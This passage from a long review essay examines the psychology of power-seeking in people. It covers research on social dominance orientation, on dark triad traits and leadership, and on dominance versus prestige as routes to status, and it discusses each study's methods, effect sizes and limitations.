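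On the other path, a child with punitive parents grows up conforming, or low in openness to experience, and sees the world as full of threats. Strong authorities and common rules then seem to offer safety. Authoritarianism and SDO can lead to similar politics for different reasons, but they don't always. In a sample of about 90 students, Pratto's team found that authoritarianism correlated at −0.51 with support for gay rights, and SDO at only −0.17. The two attitudes barely correlated with each other (0.14).

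In Duckitt's model, SDO is partly a reaction to beliefs about the world. Two equally tough-minded people could differ in SDO because only one of them believes that life is a contest. Stavrova's cynics, who wanted personal power mainly to avoid being exploited, seem to reason similarly about themselves. If the model is right, changing someone's beliefs about the world should change how much hierarchy they want.

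### Testing the steps

Results from simple surveys fit the model. Among the 924 respondents in *Big-five personality, social worldviews, and ideological attitudes* (Sibley and Duckitt, 2009), disagreeable people tended to see the world as competitive, and respondents who saw it that way scored higher on SDO. But the same pattern would appear if people who like hierarchy came to see the world as competitive in order to justify hierarchy.

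To find out whether a person's worldview or their SDO comes first, researchers measure both at least twice. If worldview predicts later changes in SDO, the worldview probably came first. A New Zealand team did this with 165 people over five months. People who saw the world as more competitive at the start had moved towards higher SDO by the end, and those who saw it as more dangerous had moved towards authoritarianism. People who were more authoritarian at the start also came to see the world as more dangerous, which the model had not predicted.

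A second New Zealand study examined the whole path from personality through worldview to SDO. It tested 247 people in early 2008, before the global financial crisis reached the country, and again in 2009, when the crisis was near its peak. Disagreeable people came to see the world as more competitive, and people who saw it as competitive increased in SDO. Here too, SDO affected worldview in turn. The two probably reinforce each other, so that someone who favours dominance notices more competition and then favours dominance more.

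Both studies have small samples for what they test. A study of 165 people will detect a true correlation of 0.2 about three times in four, but one of 0.1 only about one time in four, and effects over a few months are often that small. The two studies agree on the main steps, which is reassuring.

The evidence linking SDO to upbringing is weaker because most of it comes from people's memories. *From chaos to conviction* reports four online studies with 2,852 people in total. Those who remembered an unpredictable childhood were more likely to see the world as competitive and, partly for that reason, scored higher on SDO. However, adults who see the world as competitive may also remember their childhood as more chaotic than it was. Parents can also pass on SDO through their own attitudes and their genes. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*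 (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) builds on evidence that both genes and environment contribute to SDO.

The pandemic made it possible to test Duckitt's model on whole populations. Syropoulos, Mah and colleagues, in *Changes in dangerous and competitive worldviews during the coronavirus epidemic*, followed 1,600 Americans through its first year and found that they came to see the world as more dangerous but no more competitive. This is good evidence that the two worldviews are separate, as the model requires. The model also predicts that authoritarianism should have risen while SDO stayed the same. But in New Zealand, Zubielevitch, Sibley and Osborne (2024), in *Examining change in social dominance and authoritarianism*, found that both fell slightly during the 2020 lockdown and then recovered. The fall in authoritarianism is hard for the model to explain, though a lockdown under a left-leaning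 government may not have felt like the same threat as a year of the pandemic in the United States.

### A cause of attitudes, or a reflection of them

Some psychologists doubt that SDO is a lasting disposition. In 2003 Michael Schmitt, Nyla Branscombe and Diane Kappen argued that people cannot answer questions about "groups" in the abstract, so they think of whichever groups are on their minds, and their scores reflect how they feel about inequality between those groups. The researchers showed that SDO correlated with sexism when they drew people's attention to gender, and with racism when they drew it to race.

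In the same year Serge Guimond and colleagues in France argued that SDO follows from a person's position. People they randomly assigned to a dominant position scored higher on SDO than those assigned to a subordinate one. Random assignment provides the best available evidence that position can affect SDO, although the effects of a position held only during an experiment may soon wear off. Duckitt and Sibley (2007) cite results like these in discussing what the scale measures.

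If social position affects SDO, members of high-status groups should score higher, and many do. Men score higher than women, and Ruffman, Ruffman and colleagues, in *RWAc and SDOc*, describe higher SDO in powerful groups as the general pattern. Income fits less well. Pratto and colleagues found no link between SDO and family income among their students, and in a random survey of the Los Angeles area, richer and better-educated people scored lower. Zubielevitch and colleagues found that New Zealanders with higher incomes had slightly lower SDO five years later than expected from their earlier scores. If people simply favoured the hierarchies that benefit them, the rich should score higher, but education may offset this effect, since university tends to make students more egalitarian.

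Nour Kteily, Jim Sidanius and Shana Levin replied to the critics in 2011 with data from the same people over several years. They reasoned that if SDO merely reflected current group relations, a person's score should do little to predict their attitudes much later. According to Ho and colleagues, this study and others show that SDO predicts attitudes and behaviour towards other groups up to four years later. Researchers have since found similar results in 453 Norwegian adolescents over two years and 748 American students over four. People's SDO scores also remain stable relative to those of others. In Zubielevitch and colleagues' study of workers, scores correlated at 0.84 with scores one year later and 0.74 with scores five years later, after correction for measurement error.

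The stability of SDO scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people have the same sex and ethnicity, and much the same social class, from one year to the next. If social position produced SDO, scores would therefore be stable, and they would also predict later prejudice.

Newer panel studies get around this by separating differences between people from changes within a person. Anna may score higher than Ben on both SDO and prejudice every year because of her upbringing or social position. Her own SDO will also be a little higher in some years than in others. Researchers can estimate each person's usual level, then test whether a year in which Anna's SDO is above her usual level comes before a year in which her prejudice is above its usual level. Her sex and ethnicity can't explain such a pattern, because they don't change.

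Osborne, Satherley and colleagues (2020), in *Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Predict Annual Increases in Generalized Prejudice*, analysed ten annual waves of data from between 23,383 and 47,217 New Zealanders of the ethnic majority. When a person's SDO rose, their prejudice later rose too, and this held separately for attitudes to Māori, Pacific Islanders and Asians. *Ideological underpinnings of climate change beliefs*, which covers 72,910 people over 13 years, similarly reports that when people's SDO rose, their belief that climate change is real and caused by humans later fell.

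These are the strongest studies on the question, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that SDO is merely an effect. They can't rule out that some other change, such as new friends or a new job, might raise SDO first and prejudice a year later. They also examine the effects of SDO, while the evidence on its causes still comes mainly from the small studies of worldviews.

The best evidence that SDO both affects people's circumstances and is affected by them comes from jobs. Zubielevitch and colleagues compared occupations that mostly serve powerful groups, such as business management, finance and policing, with those that mostly serve disadvantaged ones, such as nursing, teaching and social work. Each extra standard deviation of SDO roughly doubled the chance that someone in a job serving disadvantaged groups would have moved to one serving powerful groups three or five years later.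 Working in a job that serves powerful groups was also followed by slightly higher SDO, by 0.06 of a standard deviation after one year and 0.08 after five.

The first result is based on very few people, since only 25 workers had made that move after three years and 45 after five. The second is tiny, although a career lasts far longer than five years. Evidence from training is mixed. In one earlier study, military applicants had lower SDO than civilians, and their scores rose over a four-year training programme. But a five-wave study of university students found that those with anti-egalitarian views chose different subjects from the start, and that what they studied didn't change their views.

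The critics are right that circumstances affect SDO, and social dominance theorists now accept this, describing SDO as both cause and effect. But outside the laboratory, circumstances have so far had small effects compared with the stability of the differences between people.

### Age, generation and sex

SDO appears in childhood. Ruffman and colleagues reworded the adult statements in simple language and gave them to 75 New Zealand children aged 6 to 12, who answered on a scale of thumbs up and thumbs down. Older children scored lower than younger ones, as the researchers had expected because children become less competitive over these years. Children whose mothers had higher SDO also scored higher. The fall with age needs confirmation, because the sample was small and the researchers compared children of different ages at a single time.

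Zubielevitch, Osborne and colleagues (2023) found that average SDO rises over adult life and that generations also differ from one another. They separated these two effects using 11 annual waves of data from almost 62,000 New Zealanders. In a single survey, 70-year-olds might score higher than 30-year-olds either because they changed as they aged or because they grew up in a different time. The effects of age and generation were both larger for right-wing authoritarianism than for SDO, which suggests that the times in which people grow up affect their attitude to authority more than their attitude to hierarchy between groups.

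Men score higher on SDO than women on average, which is one of the oldest findings about SDO. Pratto and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.26 between SDO and being male. In a group with equal numbers of each sex, that is a gap of about half a standard deviation. The scores overlap a great deal, and a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman about 65 times in 100. The correlation was close to zero in two of the student samples (0.11 and 0.03), but Wilson and White (2010) describe the difference as consistent across studies, unlike the sex difference in authoritarianism.

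Social dominance theory treats men's higher SDO as an important cause of other differences, including men's harsher attitudes about women and minorities. *Group differences in the legitimization of inequality* (2024) tested this idea on 3,384 New Zealanders over five years and found that it mostly failed. SDO could account for men's greater hostile sexism (open antagonism towards women), but not for differences in benevolent sexism (the patronising view that women need protection) or for differences between ethnic groups in their beliefs about ethnic inequality.

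## The dark triad and the pursuit of power

The dark triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) are more personal than SDO because they concern how someone treats other individuals. There is fairly good evidence that people with these traits want power more than others do, but much weaker evidence that they get more of it. Any advantage they have seems to come from being outgoing and bold, not from being nasty.

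### Three traits and what they have in common

Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, brought together three traits that psychologists had mostly studied separately. Machiavellianism is a manipulative personality. The psychologist Richard Christie asked people how far they agreed with statements from Machiavelli's books, and found that those who agreed more tended to be cold and manipulative in experiments and in real life. Narcissism, in the mild form measured in healthy people, combines grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and feelings of superiority. Psychopathy combines impulsiveness and thrill-seeking with little empathy and little anxiety. All three vary by degree, and a high score is not a diagnosis.

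Roughly, narcissists want admiration, Machiavellians want control over others for their own ends, and psychopaths want whatever is exciting or profitable now. Paulhus and Williams found some support for the first two descriptions. They gave 245 psychology students questionnaires on all three traits and then tested them in the laboratory. In one test, they rated how familiar they were with 90 people, events and things, a fifth of which did not exist. Narcissistic students tended to claim familiarity too readily (a correlation of 0.17). They also tended to overrate their own intelligence (0.24), as psychopathic students did to a lesser extent (0.14). Machiavellian students did neither, which makes sense if manipulators need to see things accurately.

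In Paulhus and Williams's sample, the three traits correlated at between 0.25 and 0.50, with narcissism and psychopathy the closest pair. But in *The Dirty Dozen Scale*, a Polish study of a twelve-item questionnaire, those two traits had the weakest correlation (0.18), and Machiavellianism correlated at about 0.5 with both. The difference may come from the questionnaires. According to *A primer on the Dark Triad traits* (2020), the twelve-item scale covers only the callous side of psychopathy. It therefore leaves out the outgoing, thrill-seeking side, and narcissists and psychopaths in Paulhus and Williams's sample shared extraversion.

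Low agreeableness was the only Big Five trait that all three shared (−0.36 for narcissism, −0.47 for Machiavellianism and −0.25 for psychopathy). Paulhus and Williams concluded that the three traits have a common core of disagreeableness but differ enough to need separate measurement. Stewart-Williams (2025), in *12 Things Everyone Should Know About the Dark Triad*, instead calls the core callous manipulativeness. Some psychologists describe it as a tendency to be dishonest and immodest. Others propose a general "D factor" that underlies all such traits, much as general intelligence underlies scores on different mental tests.

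These proposed cores are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference to the study of power. What each trait contains besides the core matters more. In *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, Mahadevan and Jordan (2025) follow recent work that divides the traits into parts.

| Trait | Assertive part | Hostile part | Part concerning self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | Admiration | Rivalry | None |
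| Machiavellianism | Agency | Antagonism | Planfulness |
| Psychopathy | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |

If the dark core explains why people high in the dark triad seek rank, the hostile parts of these traits should predict rank-seeking and the other parts should add little. Some evolutionary psychologists instead think that all the parts work together to help a person exploit certain environments, in which case nearly all of them should predict rank-seeking.

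Psychologists also disagree about whether Machiavellianism is distinct from psychopathy. In some studies the two correlate so strongly that they look like one trait, and some analyses find only two factors, with narcissism on its own and the other two merged. The primer defends the distinction by pointing to differences in behaviour. Psychopaths become aggressive when provoked, but Machiavellians do not. Machiavellians also manipulate people by both gentle and forceful means, whereas psychopaths use only forceful ones.

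Paulhus and Williams found that Machiavellians were, if anything, less conscientious (organised and self-disciplined) than psychopaths. Conscientiousness correlated −0.34 with Machiavellianism and −0.24 with psychopathy. This fits poorly with the distinction between the two traits, since Machiavellians are supposed to plan ahead and psychopaths to act on impulse. The older Machiavellianism scale probably identifies people who are cynical and callous, whether or not they are good schemers. Newer scales add questions on planning, but most published findings on Machiavellians come from the older kind.

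### Who wants power

Most researchers who study whether dark personalities want power ask people about their values. Kajonius, Persson and Jonason surveyed 385 Swedes and Americans for *Hedonism, achievement, and power*. All three dark triad traits were associated with valuing power. Narcissism and Machiavellianism were also associated with valuing achievement, and psychopathy with valuing pleasure, which fits the idea that psychopaths look for immediate gain. Petrov, Lim and Fillon later pooled 34 studies in *Values and the Dark Side* (2026) and found that people high in dark traits put more weight on a group of values that includes power and achievement, and less on concern for others.

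Valuing power differs slightly from being motivated by it. In *Looking under the hood*, Jonason and Ferrell asked about motives in four studies totaling 2,506 people. They found that all three traits were associated with wanting dominance and power, but only narcissists also wanted closeness to others. The results varied somewhat with the questionnaire and the sample. In *The fundamental social motives that characterize dark personality traits*, Jonason and Zeigler-Hill (2018) similarly found that Machiavellians and psychopaths cared less than others about making and keeping good relationships. These findings are consistent with the idea that, of the three groups, only narcissists need an audience.

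Dark triad traits can be only weakly linked to the power motive. *Dark triad traits, study and power motives among medical students*, a German study, found that hope of power correlated at 0.20 with narcissism, 0.12 with Machiavellianism and 0.00 with psychopathy. If the short scale it used measured psychopathy only as callousness, the zero may mean that callousness alone has little to do with wanting power. The motive test asked students to judge statements about pictures, a format that Schultheiss distrusts, so the correlations may not hold for nPower as scored by coders.

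In two studies with 591 people, Mahadevan and Jordan found that people high in any dark triad trait generally wanted status more than others who cared equally about being liked. This comparison matters because people who want status usually want to be liked as well, and people with dark personalities care less about being liked. Without it, people high in psychopathy might seem to want status no more than others do.

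When the dark triad traits were split into their parts, the assertive and hostile parts were mostly associated with wanting status, and the impulsive parts were not. Boldness and a taste for admiration also predicted wanting status, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a hostile core alone explains why people with these traits want it. But the results don't quite fit the view that all the parts work together either, because recklessness seems to contribute nothing.

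All of this evidence is self-reported, which is a problem when studying manipulative people. People high in Machiavellianism may deny wanting power, which would hide a link, while those high in narcissism may claim every kind of ambition, which would exaggerate one. Few of these questionnaires measure why a person wants power. Cynicism is part of Machiavellianism, so some Machiavellians may want power for the same defensive reason as Stavrova's cynics.

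### Narcissists and psychopaths as leaders

Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, pooled 54 samples and separated whether other people come to see someone as a leader from whether that person leads well, which earlier researchers had often mixed up. Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissists were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders, with a correlation of 0.12, or 0.16 after a correction for imprecise measurement. Other people rated narcissists' leadership about the same as anyone else's (0.03), but narcissists rated their own leadership more highly (0.29).

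Extraversion accounts for all of narcissists' advantage in emerging as leaders, and among equally extraverted people they had no advantage. Narcissism correlates at 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion correlates at 0.33 with emerging as a leader. If extraversion were narcissists' only advantage, narcissism would correlate with emergence at 0.55 × 0.33, or about 0.18. The observed correlation is 0.16, so vanity and entitlement add nothing to the advantage.

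The advantage may also fade with acquaintance. It was 0.18 when the raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, but the second figure comes from only five samples, so the gap could be chance. In an earlier study by Paulhus, students met in discussion groups over several weeks. After the first meeting they described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining, and by the end as hostile, arrogant and cold.

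Most research on leadership emergence used students in exercises such as group discussions with no appointed leader, and taking charge of a conversation for an hour is very different from rising through a company. The standard narcissism scale also partly measures whether people have influence. It includes the statement "I have a natural talent for influencing people", which some people agree with because it is true of them. Körner and colleagues found the same problem in older power scales.

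Some narcissism might even help leaders. In six of the pooled samples, which covered 1,713 people, supervisors rated leaders with moderate narcissism slightly higher than those with very little or a great deal. The pattern was weak, and only two of the six samples showed it clearly. Highly narcissistic leaders can also do damage. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* pooled 24 samples and found a correlation of 0.44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership. That figure is probably too high, because the correlation was stronger when followers rated both their leader's personality and their leader's behaviour, and people who hate their boss may well rate the boss badly on everything.

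The main evidence on psychopathy is *Shall we serve the dark lords?* (2019), in which Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 92 samples. According to their abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative one with leading effectively, and a moderate negative one with transformational leadership (inspiring followers to work for a shared goal). Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence that psychopaths fill executive suites.

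Even the weak link between psychopathy and leadership depends on how researchers define a leader. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that Landay's team found psychopathy was linked to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to how much their peers saw them as informal leaders. Psychopaths may be better at winning over the people who make appointments than at winning over colleagues. They may also exaggerate their careers to researchers.

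Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggest that psychopaths are attractive as leaders because of their boldness, which lets them act when fear holds others back. They also report that men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, whereas raters judged women with the same tendencies to be less effective. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine*, a review of research on organisations, supports the emphasis on boldness. Studies have linked boldness to effective leadership, but other psychopathic traits to abusing subordinates and making unethical decisions.

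Psychopaths who rise in organisations probably don't do so by doing their jobs well. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy were associated with poorer job performance. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, reports a more recent meta-analysis, which found that people with more psychopathic traits do their tasks worse, help colleagues less and do more to harm their organisations.

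### From the classroom to the hierarchy

Nearly all these studies measured personality and leadership at the same time. Power can make people more selfish and aggressive, so finding unpleasant people in charge doesn't show that their unpleasantness helped them gain power. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, avoided this problem by using personality scores collected before people's careers began. They studied disagreeableness, which all three dark triad traits share, and preregistered their analysis plan.

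Between 1999 and 2008, students at three American universities filled in a personality questionnaire for extra course credit. In 2018 the researchers emailed 1,558 of them, and about a third replied. Excluding people such as full-time parents and the self-employed left 457 participants, who had filled in the questionnaire an average of 14 years earlier. People who replied did not differ in personality from those who didn't.

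Participants rated their influence over important decisions and their power to reward or punish subordinates. They also reported their level in the organisation's hierarchy, which the researchers divided by the total number of levels to make large and small organisations comparable. The researchers combined these measures into one power score.

Students who had been more extraverted had more power (0.25, on a scale similar to a correlation), but those who had been more disagreeable did not (0.05, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.14). Moderately disagreeable people had no more power than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones. The result was similar for men and women, older and younger people, and harsh and friendly workplaces.

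In a second study, Anderson and colleagues followed 214 other former students over a similar period, and 540 co-workers, two to four for each participant, also rated the participant's power. The co-workers' ratings agreed well with participants' own (0.67 for power within the department), and participants did not rate themselves higher than their co-workers did, which makes the self-ratings in the first study more believable. The results were almost the same as in the first study, with 0.24 for extraversion and 0.02 for disagreeableness.

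The second study also tested why disagreeable people gained no advantage. Participants and their co-workers rated how often each participant behaved in four ways that might lead to power.

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | With extraversion as a student | With disagreeableness as a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
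| Considerate, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Competent, such as being effective at the job | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 |

Extraverts engaged more in every behavior associated with power. Disagreeable people were more aggressive but less considerate, and the correlations between disagreeableness and the other two behaviors were too small to distinguish from zero.

Suppose Ben was one standard deviation more disagreeable than Anna as a student, and the two were otherwise alike. The researchers estimate that Ben's extra aggression would put him 0.11 standard deviations ahead of her in power, because some colleagues give way to people who frighten them. His lack of consideration would put him 0.16 standard deviations behind, because generous people earn goodwill and respect, which help them gain power. The margins of error are wide enough that the two effects may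 cancel out.

The figures also imply that aggression is more strongly linked with power than the table suggests. If disagreeableness raises aggression by 0.22 and this adds 0.11 to power, then the link between aggression and power must be about 0.5 among people who are equally considerate. The overall correlation is only 0.21 because aggressive people tend to be inconsiderate, which offsets much of the power they gain through aggression.

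This explanation is less secure than the main finding because the same people rated behaviour and power at the same time. Powerful people may intimidate others because their power lets them, and co-workers may see more virtues in a colleague who has influence. The main finding doesn't have this weakness because personality was measured much earlier.

The main finding has limits. The first study's margin of error allows for a small advantage of up to 0.14, so it is compatible with the weak link that Landay's team found for psychopathy. Disagreeableness is also only a moderate indicator of the dark traits, and the samples contained few people at the extremes. All participants had attended selective American universities, and disagreeable people without a good degree might fare differently. It is also unclear whether disagreeableness helps people keep power.

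Anderson and colleagues didn't measure how much power the students wanted. Disagreeable students may have wanted more power than others and failed to get it, as Stavrova's cynics did, or they may never have wanted more. They ended up with as much power as agreeable students, so the result doesn't mean that organisations weed out selfish people.

### People who already have power

Chief executives and heads of government seldom fill in personality questionnaires, though they are the people the public has in mind when it worries about dark personalities. Much of the data comes from students, who are a poor substitute. According to Stewart-Williams, dark traits peak in early adulthood and then decline, so age alone will tend to make a class of 20-year-olds score higher than a board of directors.

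Some researchers instead infer narcissism from indirect signs, such as the prominence of a chief executive's photograph in the annual report or the ratio of the chief executive's pay to that of the second-highest-paid executive. In six samples that used such measures, covering 1,402 leaders, Grijalva and colleagues found an average correlation of zero with effective leadership. The measures are crude, because a designer may have chosen the photograph and a board usually sets the pay. These studies also can't show whether narcissism helped anyone become chief executive, because everyone in them is already a leader.

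Politics may work differently from business, and Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the 2020 findings don't directly address elections. Anderson still expects some parallels, because politicians also need allies and disagreeable politicians may find it harder to keep them.

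## Dominance and prestige as two routes to status

Anderson and colleagues found that people may gain some power by intimidating their co-workers, but that considerate and competent people gain power too. A popular theory explains both findings by proposing that in any group, some people have influence because others fear them (dominance) and some because others admire them (prestige). There is good evidence for both kinds of influence, but it is much less clear that trying to frighten people gains them influence, or that the influence lasts.

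### Why learners defer to experts

Dominance is the older route. Animals that live in groups compete for food and mates, and fighting can harm even the winner. Once each animal has learned which others can beat it, the weaker one gives way in most disputes. Biologists have found such rankings in crayfish, lizards, birds and monkeys. *The centennial of the pecking order* quotes the zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who wrote in 1935 of "a definite order of precedence" among birds. Humans also rank one another by threat, though they more often threaten someone's job or reputation than their body.

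Prestige needs a different explanation from dominance, because nobody has to give way to an admired person. Henrich and Gil-White (2001) proposed one in *The evolution of prestige*, based on how people learn. Humans learn most of their skills by copying others, which takes much less time and effort than trial and error. Some people are much more worth copying than others, so natural selection favoured learners who could pick out the most successful.

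Learning a difficult skill like hunting takes a lot of time close to an expert, who has little reason to put up with a learner. Learners therefore offer something in return, such as praise, favours, help, or giving way in disputes. Since many learners want access to the same few experts, those experts receive a great deal of deference, and so gain high rank without threatening anyone.

Newcomers can also look at whom others pay attention to instead of judging skill themselves. *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes an experiment in which young children were twice as likely to copy an adult whom bystanders were watching as one whom bystanders ignored.

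This argument explains why people seek out those they admire and avoid those they fear. It also predicts that followers of an admired person will often adopt that person's opinions, whereas people under a bully may comply without changing their minds. It explains, too, why prestige is rare or absent in other animals, which copy one another much less. The nearest parallel seems to be animals that groom or support a more skilled group member in return for food.

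Because researchers cannot observe how these dispositions evolved, they test whether fear and admiration both give people status in present-day groups. Two older schools of thought denied that they do. One held that people gain influence only by seeming useful to the group, so fear should add nothing once respect is accounted for. The other held that rank comes from conflict and threat, so respect should explain little.

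### The moon-landing experiment

Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested all three accounts in *Two Ways to the Top*. They put 191 Canadian students into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first worked alone, ranking 15 items (such as oxygen tanks and signal flares) by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a single ranking, and each member would earn an extra $5 if that ranking was good.

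Afterwards, the students privately rated one another. Eight statements measured dominance, such as "I am afraid of him/her", and eight measured prestige, such as "I respect and admire him/her". The students also rated how much each person had led the task. Two research assistants who knew nothing about the theory watched the videos and gave their own ratings.

Finally, the researchers measured influence without asking anyone to judge it. For each student, they added up how many places each item moved between the student's private list and the group's final list. If Anna put the oxygen first and the group put it second, that counted as one place. A low total meant the group ended up close to what Anna thought before the discussion.

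| Outcome | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as group members rated it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as outside observers rated it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's list to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much group members liked the student | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Ratings of dominance and prestige were unrelated (0.01), and each predicted influence among students who were equal on the other. So a pushy student's influence would not come from people mistaking pushiness for skill. The two routes also worked in the same groups, with more dominant members seeming more influential in 35 of the 36 groups and more prestigious members in 31. Students high on both had no extra influence beyond the sum of the two effects. The results were almost identical for men and women, and they held among students who were equally well liked.

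The ratings probably exaggerate the size of these effects. Together, dominance and prestige accounted for 84 per cent of the differences in how influential students seemed to their group, but only 12 per cent of the differences in how close the group's final list was to their own. The same people rated both personality and influence straight after the task, so watching a student take charge may well have led them to describe her as pushy. The average student's list was 38 places away from the group's, and a student one standard deviation above average in either dominance or prestige would have been only about two places closer.

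It is also unclear how much fear the dominant students inspired. The average dominance rating was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the scale covers enjoying control over others as well as being frightening. Many of the students rated as dominant may have been assertive rather than frightening.

The most important limit of the experiment by Cheng and colleagues is that it measured whether people came across as intimidating, not whether they tried to, and so left out people who tried to intimidate the group and failed. They chose this measure because actors who behaved in a domineering way in earlier experiments had gained no influence, which they argued was because those actors posed no real threat to anyone. The experiment therefore shows that intimidating people have influence, but not that trying to intimidate others is likely to work. This may be why it seems to conflict with the study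 by Anderson and colleagues, which began with people's personalities and so included those whose aggression gained them no influence.

In a second experiment, 59 other students wore an eye tracker while watching two minutes of clips of three people from one of the groups. They were told to imagine being in the room and consider whom they would like to work with. The students looked more at people they considered dominant and at people they considered prestigious. Each extra point on either scale went with about 2 percentage points more of their glances, after allowing for how much each person talked and where they sat. Sitting in the middle went with 6 points more.

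The link between dominance and attention was about three times as strong before the researchers controlled for speech and seating, because dominant people did much more of the talking. Talking may be one of the ways they get attention, so the smaller figure could be too cautious. But the link could also be overstated, because the researchers compared viewers' glances with the same viewers' ratings, and people may judge someone to be important because they have been looking at them. The viewers did largely agree with the original group members about who was dominant (0.79) and who was prestigious (0.66), although the clips showed only 12 people.

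### What leads a person to one route or the other

Nearly everyone uses both dominance and prestige as strategies. A teacher may frighten some pupils and be admired by others. But people differ in which strategy they rely on more, and personality is the best-documented reason. According to Cheng and colleagues, people with a reputation for dominance tend to be aggressive, narcissistic and Machiavellian, while those with a reputation for prestige tend to be agreeable and conscientious, with high self-esteem.

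Prestigious and dominant people also seem to feel different kinds of pride. Prestige goes with what psychologists call *authentic* pride, a sense of accomplishment about something one has done, and dominance goes with *hubristic* pride, a general feeling of superiority. This makes some sense, since people who take pride in particular achievements have a reason to keep achieving, while those who feel superior may expect others to give way.

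Prestige depends on having qualities that others admire. On university sports teams, the members with the most prestige were better athletes and students, gave better advice and were more altruistic. Among the Tsimane, who hunt, forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, people with the most prestige were better hunters and food producers, were more generous and had more allies. Which skills count depends on the group, so a brilliant professor may have no say in a football team. Someone without the right skills may fall back on dominance. One study found that people in powerful positions became aggressive when they felt incompetent.

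Physical strength ought to make people more likely to use dominance, because a weak person who makes threats is likely to get hurt. Some evolutionary explanations of why people differ start from this idea, but the evidence is mixed. In one pair of studies, physical fitness, early maturity and threats were the best predictors of influence among children aged 9 to 13, but had no link with it at 14 to 17. Among adults, a weapon or a few friends can cancel out a difference in strength. Strength can also earn respect, since a strong ally is useful in a dangerous place, so a strong leader isn't necessarily feared.

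Hormones may play a part. In a study of men, those with more prestige had lower resting levels of testosterone. But later experiments found that testosterone can make people more generous as well as more aggressive, so Suessenbach and colleagues suggested that it strengthens whatever desire for rank a person already has. If so, a dose of testosterone should make people who want admiration more generous and people who want to dominate more aggressive. They did not test this prediction.

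Finally, groups differ in how much dominance they tolerate. People are usually reluctant to choose a dominant leader, but according to *Rebels with a cause* they become more willing when the economy is uncertain or their group is in conflict with another. Bullying also tends to bring status in classrooms where it is normal, and when pupils have just moved to a new school and the hierarchy is not yet settled.

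The "Big Men" who lead many small-scale societies are at the other extreme. Cheng notes in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* that they have no authority to force anyone, and keep their influence only as long as they attract followers by using their skills to benefit others. In such a society, even someone who would enjoy pushing people around has good reason to be generous.

### Wanting to be feared, admired or in charge

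A reputation for dominance or prestige depends on other people, so it is a poor guide to what a person wants. Questionnaires on prestige can fail to separate having it from wanting it, as some questionnaires on power do. One prestige questionnaire includes the statement "Members of my group respect and admire me", which is about having prestige.

The scales by Suessenbach and colleagues measure what people want. The researchers began with 57 statements and goals and kept the ones that best separated the motives for dominance (the wish to coerce), prestige (the wish to be admired) and leadership (the wish to take charge). Henrich and Gil-White's theory does not include a separate wish to lead. Suessenbach and colleagues argue that leaders have a distinct kind of power, which a group grants them because it needs someone to coordinate it.

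The table gives some of the correlations among 400 people who completed the scales.

| | Dominance motive | Prestige motive | Leadership motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social dominance orientation (SDO) | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Narcissistic rivalry (putting others down) | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Narcissistic admiration (wanting to seem special) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
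| Helping others, by their own account | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Leading positions held in the past five years | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The first row suggests a modest link between SDO and personal dominance, which Pratto and colleagues did not find. People high in SDO are somewhat more likely to want to coerce others, but hardly more likely to want to lead and no more likely to want admiration.

In the admiration row, all three motives are associated about equally strongly with wanting to seem special, which is a reason not to treat the leadership motive as the virtuous one.

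General questionnaires on the power motive mainly measure the wish to lead. One of the best-known correlated at 0.85 with the leadership motive, and another at 0.89. So a finding that people who score high on such questionnaires do well at work may be weak evidence about people who want to dominate.

The three motives also predict some behaviour, though only weakly. In an online game, 250 people each decided how to split £3 with a stranger, who had to accept whatever they offered. They then received nothing from two supposed strangers and split another £3. People with a stronger dominance motive gave less in this second round (−0.17). The researchers suspected both selfishness and revenge, but the dominance motive did not predict second-round giving significantly better than first-round giving, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

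In another study, 550 British employees could give some of their £1.20 payment to charity and have their names appear on a list of top donors. Only 138 gave anything. People with a stronger prestige motive were more likely to donate, but those who did gave no more than other donors. They also said in questionnaires that they cared more about every kind of moral concern, from harm to loyalty. They may want to look good while spending as little as possible, although the effects were small and this part of the analysis was exploratory.

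The leadership motive correlated at 0.47 with rank among the British employees and at 0.28 among 278 Americans. The other two motives did not help predict rank once the researchers controlled for the leadership motive. Men in the first sample scored about half a standard deviation higher than women on the dominance motive, but men and women in the two groups of employees were equally keen to lead. Because the employees answered only once, it is possible that having a senior job strengthened their desire to lead.

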